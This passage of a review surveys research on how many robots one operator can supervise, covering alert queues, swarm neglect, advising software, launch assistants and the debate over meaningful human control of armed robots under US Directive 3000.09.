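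Making it easier to switch between robots did not clearly help. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*, tested video that the operator did not have to watch live. Their previous experiment had suggested that it reduced the time pressure of switching, so they thought it might help in larger teams. With 4, 8 and 12 robots, overall performance was very similar with both kinds of video.

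The peak came earlier in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007). Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze for eight minutes, collecting up to 22 objects. To pick up each object, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a robot's video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but teams of six and eight left more robots behind, so the best scores came with between four and six robots. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more of them from deep in the maze.

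Part of the decline was avoidable. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) studied the same task with 16 people. They point out that an operator with eight robots could have used fewer, but only three people did. Operators tended to send too many robots in and then spend the last minute ordering them out empty-handed. The limit therefore came from how people used their attention as well as how much they had.

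The gap between 4–6 robots and 8–12 shows that the limit depends on the task and the machines as much as on the person. Both ranges come from simulations published between 2007 and 2011, and in the maze the robots always had exact position data. Better autonomy should raise the limit. In the example, ten times the neglect time would raise the fan-out from 5 to 41. But real robots also fall over and lose radio contact, which lowers it. CSIRO Data61's run with four ground robots used newer autonomy, but it tested only one team size, so it cannot show where performance peaks. The old ranges are therefore a poor guide to how many current robots one person could manage.

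### Software that chooses the next robot

Operators lose a lot of capacity by not noticing problems, so an obvious remedy is to have robots report their own problems and have software decide which one the operator should handle first. Queueing theory has good methods for choosing the order. For example, taking the shortest job first provably completes the most jobs. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) simulated an operator who prioritized tasks that let robots return to autonomy sooner. The robots surveyed ground much faster than when the operator took requests in order of arrival.

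Real people gained less in two experiments that Lewis, Chien and colleagues report in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Each experiment used simulated search robots and had data from 30 people. Participants looked for victims in the robots' video and rescued robots that had broken down or got stuck. In the first experiment, with six robots, one display listed every robot in trouble, another showed only the oldest unresolved problem, and a third gave no alerts.

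People who saw the full list of alerts took 933 s in total to respond to faults, compared with 1,120 s for those who saw one alert at a time and 1,210 s for those who saw none. Only the difference between the full list and no alerts was statistically significant. People with the full list were also significantly quicker than either other group to select a robot that had a victim in view. The two displays with alerts should have worked equally well, because all the problems were equally hard and their order should not have mattered. The type of display did not change the number of victims people found.

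The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of fault, some of which took longer to fix than others. The software showed either the full list, the quickest fault to fix or the oldest one:

| Average per session | Full list | Quickest fault first | Oldest fault first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view that the operator failed to mark | 15 | 13 | 11 |
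| Time between selecting a robot and marking its victim, in total | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

People who chose for themselves fixed about as many faults as people given the quickest fault first, even though that order should have got the most fixed. They also marked victims faster once they had selected the robot, but they missed more victims and felt more frustrated. Directing the operator's attention therefore helped, probably because people who did not have to pick a robot could watch the video more closely.

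Crandall and colleagues tried a similar idea in the maze, with eight robots and 12 new participants. They used data from earlier operators to compute the best order in which to attend to robots, and predicted that following it would raise the score by nearly three points. The software either chose the robot, highlighted the robots it recommended, or left the choice to the operator. Scores did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Operators' choices agreed with the computed order about 60% of the time with highlighting and 50% without. Eight of the 12 liked highlighting best, and eight liked the automatic choice least, although participants reported a lower workload with the automatic choice.

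The prediction failed mainly because people took about 1.6 s longer per interaction when they had not chosen the robot themselves. An operator who picks a robot has usually just looked at where it is and what is wrong with it. When the software picks, the operator saves the time spent choosing but then has to work out the robot's situation. Once Crandall and colleagues put the longer interactions into their model, its predictions matched the results. The original predictions were also off because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, so people found each city in 15 s instead of 20 s.

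Lewis and colleagues likewise suggest that switching is harder when operators don't choose it themselves, particularly if the next robot is in a distant part of the map. They also suggest that operators may have ignored the queue when it conflicted with their own plans. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the averages hide

Mau argues that the figure from the fan-out formula is a *lower* bound on the largest team one person can manage, once task times vary or the robots differ. That seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who treat even a reduced figure as an upper limit. Both can be right if they are counting different things. Suppose the neglect and interaction times in the example vary at random around their averages of 120 s and 30 s, following exponential distributions. Standard queueing theory then gives these average numbers of robots in each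 state:

| Robots in the team | Working alone | With the operator | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With five robots, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, because requests bunch together and then leave gaps. A sixth robot fills some of the gaps, so the largest useful team is bigger than the formula gives. But whatever the team's size, no more than four robots can be working alone on average, and in a team of ten, half are waiting. Whether the extra robots are worth having depends on the consequences of waiting. A rover stopped in a tunnel may lose only time, but a long wait can be dangerous for the drones that Cummings and Mitchell had in mind.

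A more serious problem is that neglect time changes with the size of the team. Crandall and Cummings tried to predict the best number of robots for the maze from measurements at a single team size. People with few robots kept interfering with the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect times, while people with many robots left them to run and sent them further. The predicted fan-out therefore rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the test. Measurements with six or eight robots gave answers in the right range of four to six, but measurements with only two would have badly misled a designer. Adding wait times made the predictions more consistent but too low. None of the four published methods they tried was consistently right.

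The formula also assumes that robots work independently, but in many teams they don't. Attention spent on a relay robot, such as Bear in the Subterranean Challenge final, helps the other robots too, and changing one region's priority can redirect several robots at once. Counting interaction time robot by robot therefore overstates how much more attention such a team needs when a robot is added. In other missions the robots get in each other's way, and Olsen and Goodrich note that a crowded site or a shortage of targets can stop extra robots from helping long before the operator is busy.

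### Swarms that need time to settle

A *swarm* is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. Its behaviour may improve for a while after a command, as the robots adjust to one another. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) use the term *neglect benevolence* for the idea that an operator may get better results by leaving a swarm alone until it has settled.

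In one experiment, 21 people steered 40 simulated robots across a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. When the operator gave a new heading, each robot misjudged it by a different amount. The robots corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours', but another command brought the errors back.

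Each person did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. The delay made people wait to see what a command had done, and they gave about 18 heading commands instead of 28. The swarm stayed better connected, but people found an average of 16.7 targets instead of 19.9. With the predictive display, they gave 19 commands and found 18.9 targets, not significantly fewer than with no delay.

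The experiment therefore supports the idea that leaving a swarm alone keeps it together, but it does not show that waiting longer helps operators find more targets. A direct test would have varied how long operators waited without also delaying their information. The usual calculation of operator attention does not fit a swarm, though, because one heading command reaches all 40 robots, so a larger swarm does not necessarily take more of the operator's time. The right moment for the next command may be when performance has stopped rising.

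### Sharing robots between operators

If one person's attention limits the team, adding a second operator should help a great deal. Lee, Chien and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that people steering by waypoints were at or over their limits with 12 robots. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), they gave pairs of operators 24 robots, either 12 each or as a shared pool from which both could take any robot. Pairs with 12 each searched a slightly larger area than pairs sharing the pool but found no more victims. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared the same two arrangements with and without software that planned the robots' paths. The software improved performance, although some measures suggested that it weakened the operators' situation awareness.

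In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested what a second person adds by giving the same robots to 16 people working alone and to 16 pairs. With six robots searching buildings for bombs, a lone operator found 5 bombs in 20 minutes on average and a pair found about 7. When the task also included eight robots for clearing mines, a lone operator found 28 mines and a pair found 30.5. Most of the 65 mines lay near the entrances to buildings and the rest were harder to find, so the number of easy mines seems to have limited the results before operator attention did.

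The second person did make the work easier. In the version with mines, people in pairs reported less mental effort and time pressure than people working alone, and each answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Pairs also found more mines when one person took most of the mine-clearing robots (a correlation of 0.89). But the pairs chose how to divide the work, so the reason may be that abler pairs were more likely to specialise.

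Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to argue that an operator's spare time can be more valuable than extra robots. In the basic theory, the operator returns to a robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum, but an operator with spare time can return earlier and keep performance well above that level. In the simulation, a team performed best when its operator used about half of their capacity. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after losing a fifth of their output to communicating. These figures depend on simple assumptions, such as that performance rises and falls linearly and that the operator makes no mistakes. Even so, the fan-out is the team size at which each robot gets just enough attention to perform acceptably, and for many missions that will be more robots than the operator should have.

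## The view that an advising machine extends what one operator can do

An operator with limited attention may focus on the wrong tasks, like the people in the maze who sent in too many robots and then had to order them out empty-handed. Software could suggest the action that would help the mission most, leaving the operator free to do something else. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, argue that this lets one person accomplish more with a large team of unreliable robots without changing the robots. They tested the idea with more than 150 people.

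### Choosing an action by looking ahead

Their adviser represents the mission as a series of *states*, each a short summary of the situation, such as how many robots are idle and how many orders are waiting. In each state, the operator can choose from a list of actions, including doing nothing, and each action takes a known amount of time. A *reward function* estimates how fast the team would earn points in each state if the operator left the robots alone.

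Ideally, the software would find the best action for every state and every moment, but there are far too many combinations to compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore look only *k* actions ahead and assume that the operator does nothing after that. In the simplest case, actions have certain outcomes and a point is worth the same whenever the team earns it. The calculation is then:

value of an action, looking k steps ahead = points earned while the operator carries it out + value of the best next action, looking k − 1 steps ahead

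When no steps are left, the value is the current earning rate multiplied by the time remaining. If outcomes are uncertain, the software averages over them.

Suppose 10 minutes remain and robot A is stuck. The operator can free it in 1 minute, after which it earns 2 points a minute. Three more robots are trapped behind an obstacle. Clearing the obstacle takes 1 minute and earns nothing, but the operator can then free all three in another minute, and together they earn 6 points a minute. If the adviser looks one step ahead, it calculates 2 × 9 = 18 points for freeing A and none for clearing the obstacle, so it suggests freeing A. If it looks two steps ahead, it calculates 6 × 8 = 48 points for starting with the obstacle. Starting with A still yields only 18, because one more action is not enough to get the other three robots moving, so the adviser suggests clearing the obstacle first.

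The adviser repeats this calculation after every action, which widens the gap. Once A is free, the one-step adviser still rates clearing the obstacle no higher than doing nothing, so an operator who does only what it suggests finishes with 18 points. With two-step advice, the operator clears the obstacle, frees the three robots and then frees A, for a total of 62. An operator who frees A first and then deals with the obstacle on their own initiative gets 60. The order of the jobs makes only a two-point difference, so the low score comes mostly from the one-step adviser never suggesting that the operator clear the obstacle.

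Looking further ahead soon takes too much computing. The warehouse in the first trials had 520 possible actions, which makes about 270,000 two-step sequences and 140 million three-step ones. The software skips the many actions that are impossible at any given moment. Even so, it could look three steps ahead in under a second but could not manage four.

### Packing orders in a simulated warehouse

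In the warehouse, ten simulated robots carried shelves to packing stations. The operator unloaded products by entering their codes, packed the orders, and dealt with faults such as a fallen product that left robots stuck. Each 12.5-minute session had 26 orders and nine faults.

Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated the reward function from 150 hours of simulation without an operator. They tried more than 100 formulas for the number of orders that the team would fill in the next minute, and this kind fitted best:

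expected orders = a × (waiting orders) × e^−(penalties for obstacles and closed-off areas) − b × (idle robots)²

The formula squares the number of idle robots, so freeing one is more valuable when many are idle. Going from four idle robots to three reduces the penalty by 7b, while going from one to none reduces it by only b. Each obstacle cuts the first term by a fixed proportion, so clearing one raises the estimate immediately. With this formula, a one-step adviser is less short-sighted than the one in the worked example. In preliminary tests, the one-step adviser gave the same advice as a two-step adviser about 80% of the time.

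The software also needed estimates of how long each action takes a person. To get them, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave 30 students a naive adviser, which listed jobs in the sequence they became possible. They paid the students one shekel, about 25 cents, for each order they filled and half a shekel for each suggestion they followed. The students filled fewer than 8 orders on average, less than half the average of any group in the later trials. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the combination of naive advice and payment for following it. The results don't show how much each contributed, but they show that an adviser can greatly reduce what an operator gets done.

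In the trials themselves, people earned money only for orders. The better advisers gave these results:

| Participants | Comparison | Average orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 computer science students | No advice / one step ahead | 22 / 24 |
| 30 other computer science students | One step / two steps ahead | 23.8 / 25 |
| 30 students of other subjects | Two steps / three steps ahead | 18.4 / 21.2 |

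All three differences were statistically significant. The last group had a different series of orders and faults, so its scores are not comparable with the other groups' scores. With the original series, the two-step and three-step advisers would have given the same advice more than 90% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore drew a new series, in which the advice matched less than 85% of the time, and compared the two advisers on that. The gain from the third step applies to missions where looking further ahead changes the advice, which apparently excludes the original series.

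The computer science students followed 91.6% of the one-step adviser's suggestions but only 80.6% of the two-step adviser's, although the two-step adviser helped them more. If they followed the advice common to both advisers 91.6% of the time, then by a rough calculation they followed only about 37% of the two-step adviser's other suggestions. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that people could not see the reason for some of these. For example, clearing an obstacle while a robot waits for help looks like a mistake to an operator who hasn't thought of the next step.

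The students of other subjects don't fit this explanation well, because they followed over 98% of the suggestions from both the two-step and the three-step adviser. Perhaps they were less confident with the technology and relied on the advice more, or perhaps the new series was harder and left them less time to question the advice. The experiment changed the participants and the series at the same time, so it can't separate these effects. The acceptance rates also overstate the adviser's influence, because they count any suggested action that the person carried out while the suggestion was on the screen, including actions the person would have chosen anyway.

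### Ten robots on an office floor

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested an adviser for search missions. Ten small wheeled robots looked for green objects that stood in for survivors or fires. When a robot detected something, the operator could drive the robot closer and decide whether it had found one of the objects. Robots got stuck, lost their cameras or lasers, or dropped off the wireless network. The adviser suggested actions such as freeing a robot, sending it home for repair, checking a detection and spreading the robots out.

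The software based its reward on an estimate of how long the team would take to find its next object, and it suggested the action that would shorten this time most. The estimate was lower when more robots were active and when they were further apart. To fit the estimate, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran 150 one-hour searches in each of two simulations, with robots that never broke down and needed no operator. This avoided the expense of recording hundreds of hours of people at work, but it left out the problems the adviser was supposed to help with. They then recruited 30 students to measure how long the operator's actions took.

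The software gave later results less weight because nobody knows in advance when a real search will end. With an expected duration of 40 minutes, a result 10 minutes away counted for about 78% as much as an immediate one. Looking two or three steps ahead instead of one changed the advice in fewer than 5% of cases, so the trials used the one-step adviser. Rosenfeld and colleagues think quick gains were nearly always the better choice because the robots were so likely to break down and finds were so hard to predict.

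Each of the 44 participants searched once with the adviser and once without it, a week apart:

| Setting | People | Objects hidden | Found without / with advice | Robots' idle time without / with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office, 40 min | 16 | 40 | 31.2 / 37.7 | 1,860 s / 1,540 s |
| Simulated factory yard, 40 min | 16 | 40 | 30.1 / 34.1 | 1,455 s / 1,053 s |
| Real office floor, 15 min | 12 | 20 | 7 / 14.1 | 3,244 s / 2,720 s |

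All but four people found more objects with the adviser, and participants followed more than 95% of its advice even though nobody paid them to. The comparison was fairly demanding, because operators without the adviser still had spoken messages from robots in trouble and a list of requests in order of arrival.

On the real office floor, advice doubled the number of finds. Less idle time cannot fully explain the increase, because the share of time the ten robots sat idle during the 15-minute mission fell only from 36% to 30%. The area searched rose by about half, from 305 to 462 m², perhaps partly because of the advice to keep robots apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the adviser could help more because people felt more pressure with real robots, which some said they were afraid of damaging. With 12 participants and a single building, the size of the gain is much less certain than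 its direction.

These results are better than those from the maze study, where software highlighted or selected the next robot without significantly affecting scores. Rosenfeld and colleagues' adviser named an action as well as a robot, so the operator had less to work out after switching. It also based its advice on measured times for each action. Either feature might explain the better results, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

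### Advice for a team of drones

Training on robots that never need help is harder to justify for drones in a changing environment, where much of the mission depends on what the operator does. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) replace the trouble-free simulation with one that imitates real operators. Rosenfeld was also on this team.

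One operator searches a simulated town with six drones, which scan small areas in parallel strips. A detector gives each suspected person a confidence score, and the operator sets two thresholds for that score. If the score is above the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to judge the picture. If the score is between the two, the drone takes a closer look and sends an alert that expires if the operator is busy. If the closer look raises the score above the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits. Otherwise it dismisses the detection and moves on.

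The thresholds therefore affect how long drones are delayed as well as the number of false alarms. Suppose they are 40 and 70. A tree branch that scores 75 holds up a drone until the operator responds, while one that scores 50 causes only a short detour. Raising the higher threshold to 80 would avoid the wait at the first branch, but the drone would also move on from a real person who never scores above 75. The best setting depends on how cluttered the area is and how quickly the operator can clear alerts. The operator can change both thresholds, as well as the drones' height and speed, for each type of terrain.

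Barr and colleagues built their adviser in several steps:

- They recorded people running the mission without advice. For each person they measured how long every kind of action took and how often the person judged real and false detections correctly.
- They then simulated each person's mission again many times, with small variations. The simulated operator worked at that person's speed and made mistakes at that person's rate, but sometimes handled a different alert or changed a search setting at random.
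- This gave about 1,000 *synthetic trajectories*, which are artificial records of the state of the mission and the operator's actions over time.
- They trained a model on these records to predict how well the rest of a mission would go from any given state. Finds are rare, so the score it predicted could also include things like the area covered and how long alerts had waited.

During a mission, the software predicts the result of each possible action and shows the operator the three with the best predicted results. It can suggest handling a particular alert, changing a threshold or reclassifying an area. It also prioritizes stuck drones, because operators who left drones stuck for longer generally found fewer targets. This is limited evidence for the priority, since more skilled operators may have been quicker at everything.

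The predictions were off by 0.55 on average, on a scale from 1 to 22. Barr and colleagues also generated 60 synthetic missions, six from each of ten people. A program that sorted similar missions into groups, with each person's real mission in a different group, put 58 of the 60 with the mission they came from. A direct measure of distance gave a weaker result. All six synthetic missions were closest to the person's own real mission for only six of the ten people, and for three others the person's own mission came second. The software could therefore reproduce a style of work fairly well. They tested separately whether it could identify which changes would help, using the hardest case, the thresholds. For five of the recorded operators, raising both thresholds gave the best results in simulation, but the model ranked this first in only 11% of states. In the rest it suggested dealing with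 a detection. It never suggested lowering the thresholds, which would have been wrong for all five. An operator needs to raise a threshold only once, so 11% may well be often enough.

In the trial, each person searched for 20 minutes in four scenarios, two with the adviser and two without. Each scenario had 18 to 20 targets. With advice, people found 20% more targets and the drones covered 26% more of the area. The area result is strong (p = 0.002). The target result is borderline, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test for improvement only. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

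People changed search settings or area types 6.75 times per mission with the adviser, and 4.25 of those changes followed its advice. Without the adviser, they made 2.25 changes. The advice seems to have prompted a kind of action that people otherwise neglected, perhaps because no alert reminds them to do it. Operators still handled many detections that were not on the list of suggestions, partly because the list took a few seconds to update. In an early version, the adviser's messages had their own tab, and operators often missed important ones because they felt under pressure to answer the drones' messages. Putting both kinds of message in one list, in different colours, made them easier to follow.

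### More from the same team, or a bigger team

These trials show that a robot team of fixed size gets more done when its operator has advice, but none tested whether advice lets one person manage more robots. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that it does, but their operators always had ten robots. Barr and colleagues asked people how many drones they thought they could manage, and the average answer was 7.5 with the adviser and 6.8 without it. Those answers are only opinions, since everyone had flown six.

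A direct test would compare several team sizes with and without advice, to see whether advice changes the team size at which performance peaks. The closest evidence that Rosenfeld and colleagues mention comes from RoboLeader, an earlier assistant that turned the operator's intentions into instructions for the robots. Missions generally went faster with it, but teams of eight robots still did worse than teams of four. This result is discouraging, but it does not rule out a benefit from advice, because RoboLeader didn't advise the operator on what to do next.

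Advice did not clearly make the work easier either. In the warehouse, people rated their workload at 50 out of 100 without an adviser and 55 with one-step advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Barr and colleagues' participants gave almost identical ratings, 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. Only the search missions with ground robots showed signs of a lower workload. On the real office floor, for example, the average fell from 62 to 55, but the p-values met only the looser 10% standard. An operator who is just as busy as before has no spare attention for extra robots, even if they now get more done each minute.

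### Alerts from simulated futures

Much of this advice depends on frequent updates from the robots. Where radio coverage is poor, a supervisor may have to give a robot a long list of conditional orders and then hear nothing until it returns. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) considers a disaster area of several square kilometres where robots can report only near a few radio beacons. The software it presents warns the supervisor when current orders are likely to go wrong.

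The software turns each robot's orders into a *state machine*, a diagram of its possible tasks and the conditions for moving from one to another. When a robot returns with new information, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times, starting from the last known state of every robot and adding random breakdowns. If something unwanted happens in a larger share of these runs than the limit the supervisor has set, the software raises an alert.

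To make this work, someone has to define the unwanted event precisely. The software uses *probabilistic temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. Suppose robots i and j are to meet at place X between times t₁ and t₂, and the supervisor wants a warning if they have at least a 30% chance of missing each other. The condition is:

P≥0.3 [ □(t₁,t₂) ¬(Lᵢ = X ∧ Lⱼ = X) ]

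L is a robot's location, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the square means "at every moment in this period". The whole line means that there is at least a 30% chance that the two robots are never at X together. Replacing the square with a diamond, ◇, changes "at every moment" to "at some moment". The alert would then go off if the robots were likely to be apart at any point in the period, even if they met a minute after it began. The paper's formula has the diamond, although the description beside it uses the word "never". Al-Hussaini and colleagues want supervisors to be able to write their own conditions, and a slip like this would produce many false alarms.

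A supervisor might also need help predicting whether a robot will miss a meeting. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, by Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta, describes a robot ordered to put helping a disabled robot ahead of keeping a meeting. If another robot breaks down near its route shortly before the meeting, it stops to help and may arrive late. A breakdown far away or much earlier doesn't affect the meeting. In the paper's simulations, the chance of a missed meeting after a report of one disabled robot ranged from 0 to 41%, depending on where and when the breakdown occurred. A supervisor under pressure would find that chance very hard to work out.

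Some unwanted events are so rare that random simulations hardly ever produce them. In one example, the supervisor orders a robot to help any disabled robot but forgets to add "which has not been helped yet". If the first attempt fails, the robot goes back to exploring, finds the same disabled robot and tries again, possibly for ever. In 20,000 random simulations this had an estimated probability of 0.00015, or about three cases. The software can instead force the breakdown that starts the loop in every run, count how often the loop follows, and multiply by the probability of the breakdown:

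P(loop) = P(loop if the breakdown happens) × P(breakdown)

With this method, 500 simulations gave an estimate of 0.00013. Al-Hussaini and colleagues say it needs at least 100 times fewer simulations, but by their figures, 500 against 14,000, it needs 28 times fewer. The method also works only if the software forces the right events. If a loop could start in some other way, the estimate would be too low.

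The software can answer a few questions with certainty, without simulation. If a robot is 2 km from a meeting place and cannot travel faster than 1 m/s, it cannot be there in 30 minutes. The software can also search the state machine for a route from the robot's present task to another, such as a rescue in area 2. If there is no route, the robot will not carry out that rescue unless another robot can bring it new orders. These conclusions are more trustworthy than the simulated probabilities because they don't rely on guesses about how often robots break down, but they require complete records of every robot's orders.

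The 2019 work had no human participants, so it could show only that the software detected problems. *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with supervisors by the same researchers. By then the software also suggested which tasks to give the robots. Supervisors who used it made better and faster decisions, their missions went better, and they needed little training. People who trusted automation more did better with the alerts, and agreeable and conscientious people benefited most. Trusting an alert system helps when its alerts are mostly right, so this finding is little evidence of how the same people would cope with poor ones.

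### An assistant for launching robots

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built an assistant for a more predictable part of the operator's job. CoSTAR, its team in the Subterranean Challenge, had relied on a crew member who went through a paper checklist and told the operator what to do next. Before the final, DARPA cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, including the operator. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, the software that took over the checklist.

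Setting up and launching four robots involves about 60 tasks. For each one, Copilot stores how long it takes, when it may start, when it must finish and which tasks must come first. A planning program puts the tasks in order and revises the plan every 1.5 seconds, or when a task runs late or the operator changes strategy. If no plan meets all the deadlines, the program relaxes some. Copilot carries out some tasks itself, checks whether they worked, and retries a failed task several times before telling the operator. People still do the physical jobs, such as pressing a robot's power button, and the operator decides whether each robot may enter the course.

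An earlier version of Copilot left most of the work to the operator, who had to start tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they were finished. It saved the operator from remembering the sequence of tasks but required extra interactions with Copilot. It also showed only the four tasks closest in time, which worked poorly with several robots because the operator often had to postpone a task and do others out of order. The developers therefore automated more tasks and put each robot's tasks next to its status on the screen.

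In one preliminary run at the final event, CoSTAR launched six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. At the 2020 round, without Copilot, each robot took more than 5.5 minutes on average. In a 60-minute mission, six robots could spend at most 360 robot-minutes on the course. If they enter at even intervals, launching them all in 5.5 minutes instead of 33 adds about 96 robot-minutes, over a quarter of that maximum.

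The team also redesigned how the operator reviewed detections. A review used to take about 90 seconds, so 40 of them would have filled the hour. The operator had to click through several screens, check the position in a separate program and type in any corrections. The new interface showed the pictures and the map together and let the operator drag a marker to the right place. The team aimed for 15 seconds per review and reports that this became possible. It could then lower the detector's threshold and have the operator check nearly six times as many detections in the same total time. Much of the saving came from faster handling of the report, which is the best place to save time because a shorter look at the picture would make the operator's judgement less reliable.

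Kaufmann and colleagues compared competition runs more than a year apart rather than running a controlled experiment, and in that time the interface, the software, the crew and the team's experience had all changed. Copilot probably explains much of the improvement in launch speed, since its job was to coordinate launches, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other changes. The team left measuring the operator's workload to future work. In field tests the team ran up to 11 robots at once, but it preferred six in competition because more would have overloaded the radio network.

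### Assistants based on language models

A language model could let an operator ask for what they want in ordinary words, such as "which drone can reach the car park first?", instead of searching through menus and maps. It might also explain suggestions. This could help with advice like the warehouse's two-step plans, if people rejected those plans because they could not see the reason for them.

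Barr and colleagues cite a 2024 system that uses language models to let operators communicate with a team of drones. Its developers did not test it with people or evaluate whether it could produce its comments in time. The system shows that such an interface can be built, but we don't know whether it would help an operator find more targets. That could depend on timing. Barr and colleagues' own adviser took only a few seconds to update, yet operators were already handling detections before the new suggestions appeared.

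## The argument over giving a person the final decision

In all the trials above, operators were free to ignore the AI's suggestions. Campaigners, lawmakers and some soldiers want people to keep that freedom wherever a robot could do serious harm, for reasons beyond better mission scores. Critics answer that an operator can have the final decision and still have very little control over what happens. Most of the argument is about weapons and government decisions, because governments have written rules for those, but much of it also applies to rescue teams.

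### Why people want a human to decide

One reason to give a person the final decision is that people know things the sensors cannot pick up. A robot might choose the shorter of two tunnels when a miner has just told the operator that the shorter one floods after rain. In war, this kind of context can decide whether an attack is legal. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A detector may correctly label a man with a rifle but miss that he is trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch (2023) therefore calls human judgment essential for complying with the law.

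The argument for giving a person the final decision doesn't require people to be reliable. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment while acknowledging in the paper's title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, how badly soldiers can err.

People can also weigh risks on behalf of others. A detector can help estimate the chance that a survivor is there, but the threshold for sending a report also depends on how much danger rescuers should face for a stranger. A team can set the threshold beforehand and let the software apply it, but it can go out of date. Suppose the team starts with the 10% threshold from the earlier example. If the roof then starts to crack and a wasted trip becomes as bad as a miss, the threshold should rise to 50%, but someone has to realise that the roof changes the decision.

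Finally, a person can answer for the decision. Investigators can ask an operator why they passed over a signal, and the employer can retrain or dismiss them. Holding the operator responsible is fair only if they could see what was happening and could have changed it.

### What control takes besides a button

*Meaningful human control* is the usual name for a final decision that passes this test. The term has no agreed definition, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). In their account, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. At least one person involved in its design or use must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. A robot out of radio range could meet these conditions if people had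 limited its task carefully enough, but an operator who approves every request without looking would not.

To have control, an operator needs information, time, competence and the power to refuse. The information has to include more than the machine's conclusion, because an operator who sees only a label such as "armed vehicle, 92%" has nothing to check it against.

Supervising several robots leaves an operator little time for each decision. If ten robots each ask for approval every two minutes, the operator has 12 seconds per decision and no time for anything else. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, problems that operators had not noticed waited over four minutes on average. A request to fire is probably easier to notice than a drone that needs a new plan, but a delay that long casts doubt on the 30-second limit for vetoes in one version of their software. *AI military targeting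 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar worries from a hearing in Washington.

A competent operator knows the task, the robots and roughly how often the detector is wrong in places like this one. They also need to be able to refuse without being worse off for it. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, a tired operator will tend to approve.

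A stop button is useful only if the robot can stop safely. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, point out that a humanoid robot must keep balancing even when it loses its network connection. When two humanoids carry something together, a movement error in one can travel through the load and unbalance the other. Stopping one robot mid-lift could therefore cause the accident the operator was trying to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues list accountable human oversight among the open problems for fleets of humanoids.

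### Directive 3000.09: armed robots

The main US policy on armed robots is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. The Arms Control Association notes that the directive never clarifies what is "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the UN.

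The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. If an operator picks out a column of three tanks and a missile steers itself to them, the missile is semi-autonomous. A drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. Weapons that an operator only watches and can stop are also autonomous, so the directive allows control on the loop and does not require a person to approve each attack.

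An autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the interface, training and tactics have been shown to let people exercise the required judgment. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator for more input.

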